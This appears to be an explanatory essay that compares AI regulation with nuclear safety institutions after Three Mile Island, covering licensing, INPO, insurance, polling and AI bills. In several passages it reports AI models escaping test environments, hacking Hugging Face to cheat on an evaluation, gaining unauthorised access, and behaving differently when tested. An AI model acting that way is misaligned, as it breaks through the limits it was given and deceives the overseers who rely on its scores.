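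The COVID-19 example has weakened since then. According to the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures*, the White House banned federal funding for gain-of-function research in July 2026, after a similar order the year before. Such research alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. The orders came more than five years after the pandemic began, and after many people had come to suspect that the virus came from a laboratory. That fits lc's view that people act against a disaster once they can blame somebody for it. It also shows that a response to a disaster may come long after observers have concluded that there won't be one.

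### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses when the models escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and they broke in to cheat, obtaining information that raised their scores. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July 2026 and had gone to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part five days after the announcement.

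Many people called this a warning shot. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, called it "an important wake-up call" about both loss of control and security at AI companies. The post *Warning shots* counts it among less harmful events that can still draw attention to the danger and help change policy.

Others saw less novelty in the incident. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit the safety of systems in nuclear plants, focused on ordinary engineering. The test environment was connected to a service for downloading software, so it was never fully sealed, whereas nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. In her view, the incident reflects the company's standards as much as its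 models' abilities. Several experts also thought its severity was hard to judge because OpenAI had not said how long the models ran or what instructions they had.

In April, Anthropic had disclosed an earlier incident in which an internal deployment of its Mythos model gained unauthorised access. The company found out when a researcher eating lunch in a park received an email from the model. Nuclear power had a similar history, with several accidents from the 1950s to the early 1970s, some of them fatal, that attracted far less attention than TMI. One reason for such differences, according to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, is that an event works as a warning only for people who already have some idea of what it would mean.

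### A reporting threshold above the warning

No law required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents. But Booth reports that an incident counts only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal think tank LawAI said that with so high a threshold, companies would have to report "only the most grievous incidents". Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said that the version the legislature passed would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He blamed the change on lobbying by OpenAI, Bloomberg and the venture capital firm a16z, which Marc Andreessen co-founded.

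Such a threshold would probably have covered the TMI accident, since its direct cost was at least $1 billion. But it might well have missed the smaller accident that prompted the Babcock & Wilcox engineer's unheeded warning, and the lessons of that accident could have prevented TMI. If rules cover only disasters and obvious near-disasters, companies decide whether anyone else learns of the early warnings.

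### Opinion and politics since July

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most useful series of polls, in which people choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on.

| Survey | AI among the top five issues |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
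| October 2026 | 21% |

The steepest rise came after the incident, but the series has no reading from just before July, so the increase up to August could have happened at any time since December. The pattern also looks different from 1979, when support for nuclear power dropped within days of TMI and then partly recovered. Concern about AI grew month by month through the autumn, which looks more like the effect of continuing news than of one shock. Support for more regulation rose only six points from December to October, to 66 percent, and AI remained far behind the cost of living, which 61 percent placed in their top five.

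*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by September the heads of leading AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump was resisting one. In the poll it describes, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of it. In lc's account of nuclear power, experts had insisted that a meltdown was impossible, whereas an AI accident would confirm what some of the industry's own leaders had predicted. People might feel less betrayed as a result, or they might be angrier that the companies carried on.

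*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) finds that distrust already extends to supporters of both parties. When Navigator Research let people pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, only 21 percent included AI companies. Data centres had also become a prominent issue in major election races by October. But people object to data centres for several reasons, including higher energy costs, so a vote against one is poor evidence of a reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

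In Congress, Democrats have proposed banning superintelligence or pausing advanced AI development, and a bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran to require a "kill switch" on advanced systems has support in both parties. But Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that company executives saw no chance of regulation passing at the time. In Europe, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the EU's AI Act, The Next Web reported in October, and if they are right, Europe has a gap much like the American one.

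The incident led to attention, proposals and possibly an investigation, but nothing like a halt. This is evidence against the idea that any alarming AI accident will cripple the industry. But it is a weak test of the backlash argument, because the victim was a company and nobody had to leave home, whereas TMI made families near the plant fear for their children. Five months is also a short time, given how long American opinion took to settle after 1979.

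### Planning for the day after

Top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms have been privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event, according to Curi. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet access, or even power and water, and many people in the industry expect such an event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it runs such exercises but does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

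The planners assume that the public would turn on the companies and that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly. They also see obstacles that anti-nuclear campaigners did not face. Much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure, and open-weight models would remain available whatever Congress did. Blame could also be hard to assign. A recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations was closer to Hobson's confused disaster than to an accident at a reactor with one owner. A hacker allegedly used tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it.

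The companies are preparing mainly by educating members of Congress, hoping to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. This makes sense if frightened lawmakers adopt whatever proposal is ready, but it gives the companies a head start in writing the rules they will have to follow. Advocates of stricter rules have the same reason to prepare.

One Democratic aide told Curi that Washington can put party differences aside in a real crisis, citing COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crash. COVID-19 is also used as an example on the other side of the argument, but the two uses are compatible. In both emergencies, Congress quickly agreed to spend money on limiting damage that had already begun. Rules to prevent a repeat took longer and divided the parties more. The main financial reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, came almost two years after the crash and passed with very few Republican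 votes.

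## Studies of institutions: the NRC and INPO as models for AI

The response to TMI needed little new legislation, because the NRC could already order changes at any reactor. The Kemeny Commission doubted that the agency was fit to use this power. It found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it neglected the ones already running. Safety reviews concentrated on large, sudden pipe breaks rather than smaller leaks like the one at TMI, and the agency had no systematic way to learn from mishaps. It was also unclear how much authority the five commissioners had over their staff. The commission wanted to replace them with a single administrator answerable to the president. Carter kept the five-member structure but in 1980 gave the chairman more power, especially in emergencies.

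The NRC expanded its force of resident inspectors, set up an office to study operating problems, and demanded better instruments, training and emergency plans. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf describe the history of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each chain of failures is and how much harm it would do. A 1975 government study introduced the method for reactors, but the NRC distanced itself from the study because its data were uncertain and it left out some causes of accidents. Yet the study had rated the type of accident that happened at TMI as one of the most probable. After 1979 the NRC returned to the method, and regulators paid more attention to human error and management.

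### Whether the reforms worked

Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with the same make of reactor as TMI, allows an unusually direct comparison of conditions before and after the accident. The near miss behind the unheeded Babcock & Wilcox memorandum happened there in 1977. In June 1985 the plant lost all the water to its steam generators and its relief valve stuck open, much as at TMI. This time the operators closed a backup valve and restored the water before the core was damaged. Training had improved, but the equipment still failed badly six years after the accident.

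In 2002 workers at the same plant discovered that acid from leaking coolant had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. NRC staff had wanted the plant shut for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the decision.

The industry's overall record is better. No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979, and a rough calculation suggests that this is more than luck. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a 1981 study that inferred from insurance premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The 1975 government study had estimated once in 20,000. American reactors have run for well over 4,000 reactor-years since then, so at the insurers'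 rate there would have been about ten such accidents.

Either the insurers were far too pessimistic or the plants became much safer. The second explanation is more likely, because a 1992 NRC analysis of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate than the government's. But INPO was working on the same plants throughout, so the record cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the NRC.

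### Licensing before operation

Guerra and Khlaaf describe a typical sequence in which the regulator reviews a reactor's site and design, then its construction, then its operation, and must authorise each step before the owner can proceed. The burden of proof is on the company, which has to show that it understands and controls the risks.

An AI agency on this model could require approval before a large training run, before a company used the resulting model internally, and before release. At each point the developer would have to show that the risk of catastrophe was below a set limit. Approval for internal use would matter because the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, when a licence that covered only public release would not yet have been required.

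Supporters of this cause often cite David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety lead whose views Chen reported in October. He oversaw safety reports for 12 model releases and led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, according to Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026). He thinks the time for trial and error is over and wants layers of redundancy to keep inevitable human mistakes from becoming disasters.

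According to Chen's headline, the safety staffer who quit OpenAI wants AI "regulated like nuclear power plants". However, in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) describes him as urging labs to run like nuclear plants, which they could do without a licensing agency. His argument supports licensing only if companies won't build those layers of safeguards unless forced to. He blames recent errors at OpenAI on fast, loose work, which gives some reason to think they won't.

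Setting a limit on risk is easier than showing that a developer has met it. In 1986 the NRC adopted the goal that a reactor should add no more than a thousandth to a neighbour's existing risk of dying in an accident. Engineers estimate such risks by combining the failure rates of individual parts. Suppose a cooling pump fails once in 100 years and its backup fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, both happen together about once in 10,000 years. But if an operator can misread a gauge and turn both off, much as happened at TMI, the failures aren't independent and the multiplication is invalid.

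AI developers have no long record of component failures to put into the calculation, and their safeguards may also fail together. Robinson warns that models are getting better at recognising tests and may behave differently once in use. Several tests could therefore miss the same dangerous tendency. A valve in a nuclear plant, by contrast, works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. For now, an AI licence would have to rest largely on expert judgement about a developer's precautions, because nobody could measure whether the developer met a precise numerical limit.

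### ALARA and the regulator's incentives

Opponents of nuclear-style regulation argue that it has no natural stopping point. Their usual example is ALARA, the rule that radiation exposure must be kept "as low as reasonably achievable," even when it is already below the legal limit. The rule draws on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Under that assumption, every further reduction in exposure has some benefit.

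The word "reasonably" is supposed to limit this. But Jack Devanney, an engineer, argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* that regulators judge what is reasonable partly by what the industry can afford. If a better design saves money, they can demand that the company spend the savings on safety, so nuclear power never becomes cheap.

The way people assign blame adds to the problem. They readily blame the NRC if a reactor it licensed melts down, but they rarely trace deaths from coal smoke back to the agency when its demands deter a company from building a reactor. An AI regulator would likewise escape blame if it delayed a model that could have helped doctors find new treatments.

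Guerra and Khlaaf reply that critics misunderstand ALARA. It requires companies to weigh further reductions in exposure against cost and practicality, and it doesn't require reductions that aren't worth making. They argue that where officials or companies apply it too cautiously, the remedy is to correct the practice. They add that the main international radiation bodies still support the linear model because the evidence for a safe threshold is weak. Guerra and Khlaaf also point out that nuclear projects run late for many other reasons.

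The arithmetic favours them more than one might expect. The NRC has long put a dollar value on each person-rem of exposure avoided, at first $1,000 and later $2,000. (A person-rem is one rem to one person, or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people.) The TMI accident gave 2 million people about a thousandth of a rem each, or 2,000 person-rem. At the higher value, preventing all of that exposure would have been worth $4 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of a reactor. Officials may ignore the formula. But the costly backfits after TMI were mostly meant to prevent meltdowns, and ALARA is chiefly a rule about routine exposure, so it cannot explain much of that expense. The argument about blame is harder to answer because it applies to every safety rule.

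But political pressure can overcome a regulator's caution. In May 2025 an executive order described ALARA and the linear model as unscientific and gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on any new reactor. A companion order promoted reactors to power AI data centres at Department of Energy sites. The department also began a pilot programme whose reactors need no NRC licence. Guerra and Khlaaf object that the government is asking the public to accept more risk to benefit AI companies rather than to secure the public's own electricity supply.

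This weakens the prediction that a safety agency must become ever stricter. It also shows that a strict AI agency might not stay strict. The agency would regulate the industry whose demand for power helped to loosen the nuclear rules, and the government could cite the same race with China as a reason to loosen the AI rules.

### How INPO works

Utilities founded INPO without federal direction, and the Kemeny Commission named it as a suitable body to set standards and evaluate plants, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities visits a plant and spends about two weeks watching people work. The engineers run similar plants, so they notice shortcuts an outsider would miss. The team reports privately to the plant's managers, and INPO rates the plant from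 1 (best) to 5.

The chief executives then learn at an annual meeting how their plants compare. INPO cannot fine anyone, but the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose reactors it puts at risk. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, calls the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

Insurance and the law reinforce this pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the plant owners, covers only INPO members and considers the inspections when it sets premiums. If a company still won't improve, the NRC can take away its licence. INPO once gave the NRC damaging information about a plant owner, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

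In *Hostages of Each Other* (1996), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained that each owner was willing to accept inspection in return for the chance to inspect its rivals, because TMI had hurt them all. Rees regarded the result as unusually successful self-regulation. Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

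That finding also shows that reactor operators have a financial incentive for safety that AI companies may lack. Even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive, so the habits that make a reactor safer often make it more profitable. An AI developer similarly gains from a model that crashes less often, but gains much less from discovering that the model could help somebody build a weapon.

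When one company's problems can hurt the whole industry, companies can also become secretive. TMI's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to expose bad practice on both sides. The parties then settled abruptly, under pressure from other plant owners who feared more bad publicity. If the trial had continued, the public and other engineers might have learned more about what went wrong.

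### Shared liability and insurance

Before 1979, the Price-Anderson Act made plant owners share some of the cost of an accident. The original 1957 law required them to carry insurance and capped their liability, with the government covering part of the remainder. A 1975 amendment required every reactor owner in the country to contribute if the claims from an accident exceeded that insurance, regardless of who was at fault.

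Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* observes that this shared liability produced no effective self-regulation until TMI. Trout suspects that owners gave little thought to a liability they would face only after a disaster. Another explanation is that the liability was small. In 1979 an owner could have owed at most $5 million per reactor, against about $166 million now. Insurers paid out roughly $71 million over TMI, too little to trigger the second layer. So the history shows that a small shared liability did not create an INPO, but it is poor evidence about what a large one would do.

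The record of insurers is mixed too. American Nuclear Insurers, an investor-owned pool that covers harm to the public, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it rates badly. Its ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with INPO's own safety index. But it insured plants before TMI and did not prevent the accident. Trout grants that sceptics have a point, but takes this as a sign that mutuals like NEIL do better, since their customers own the insurer and can put pressure on one another. One accident is weak evidence, though he also cites other industries where mutuals have done well.

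For AI, Trout proposes requiring the few most advanced developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance against specified catastrophes. They could not buy it from their own subsidiaries, which would have little reason to challenge them. Insurers told him that the market probably could not supply much more than $500 million of cover, so he wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to force insurers into a pool if the developers don't. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up that could benefit from such a mandate, although the company did not fund the research. Like licensing, the plan is weak because nobody knows how to price the risk. Insurers could still require particular precautions, but they would first have to know which ones work.

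### Rivals as inspectors

Bhardwaj wants AI companies to follow the nuclear industry's example now, before an accident makes them lose their credibility. He cites a rogue AI that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia as a warning. He considers government regulation essential but thinks the companies could act sooner.

He uses the word "hostages" for both the shared reputation that gave Rees's utilities a reason to cooperate and the pressure to match a reckless rival, which discourages AI companies from cooperating. Utilities in 1979 felt little of that pressure. Most were regional monopolies, so a company lost no customers by showing its neighbour how to run a plant better.

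AI developers compete for the same customers, and their safety work can reveal how they build their models. An engineer on loan from a rival would have the expertise to inspect them but might also spy on them. Permanent inspectors bound to secrecy would partly solve this problem, but they would lack some of the current, practical knowledge that makes INPO's visits useful. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to delay a product may be breaking it. Trout thinks a government mandate could protect them where safety is concerned.

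AI has only a few leading developers, so their chief executives can meet more easily than dozens could, but each company is also harder to discipline. If one large developer walked out, the remaining members could no longer claim to represent the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, might grow into something like INPO, but Trout thinks it has a very long way to go.

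Open-weight models would be harder for a body like INPO to oversee. INPO can inspect every American plant because each one has an owner and a location. An open-weight model may have thousands of users running altered copies, and an industry body cannot visit them or cancel their insurance. It could inspect the developer before the developer releases a model, if the developer had joined. But an accident involving a copy could still damage the reputation of every AI company, including those that followed the rules.

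The industry body would also need the backing of a regulator. On 29 September 2026 President Trump announced a voluntary accord in which AI companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board supervision. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that it has no effective means of enforcement. INPO's members have moral obligations too, but they also need an NRC licence to operate.

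### Who joins when membership is voluntary

Reputation alone has so far brought few new reactor companies into such a system. In April 2026 Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in the Department of Energy's pilot programme, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join that year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was "too early" to commit fully before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors.

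Three months later TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as a full member. It had received its NRC construction permit in March, started building in Wyoming in April and planned to apply for an operating licence by March 2028. TerraPower had already belonged to the supplier programme, so INPO had not won over a sceptic.

The contrast suggests that companies join when they are about to need a licence and insurance, and that fear of a shared bad reputation is a weaker motive. The start-ups may also have had other reasons not to join, since many had designs only on paper and INPO developed around much larger reactors. Some may join later, as INPO expects. But an AI start-up could have a powerful model in use long before it reached a comparable stage, and it would need neither a licence nor catastrophe insurance to do so.

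The start-ups also expose a weakness in the nuclear system. Nieh has defended plans for fewer NRC inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, which INPO helped to create. But pressure from the regulator helped make self-regulation work, and fewer inspections would remove some of that pressure. Any government that relied on an AI version of INPO would also be tempted to reduce its oversight after a few years without a serious accident.

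### Illinois and the Anthropic bill

Current proposals for AI take parts of both nuclear institutions. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit resembles an INPO visit more than an NRC licence because it checks a company that is already operating. But a single INPO staff compares all the plants, whereas separate AI auditors could reach different verdicts on similar practices. The audits are also compulsory, which avoids the trouble INPO has had with the start-ups.

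On 16 October, Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill is further from the nuclear model. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence, which could make it easier for a developer to pick a lenient evaluator. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

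That reverses the NRC's approach, in which the company has to make its case before it may operate. While the risks of AI are so hard to measure, whichever side has to prove its case will often fail. A licensing system would therefore delay some safe models for years, and the bill might leave the government unable to stop a dangerous model even when it had strong grounds for worry.

The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this part "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite the provision. If the final wording covered the Illinois law, Congress could end the annual audits before the first one took place.
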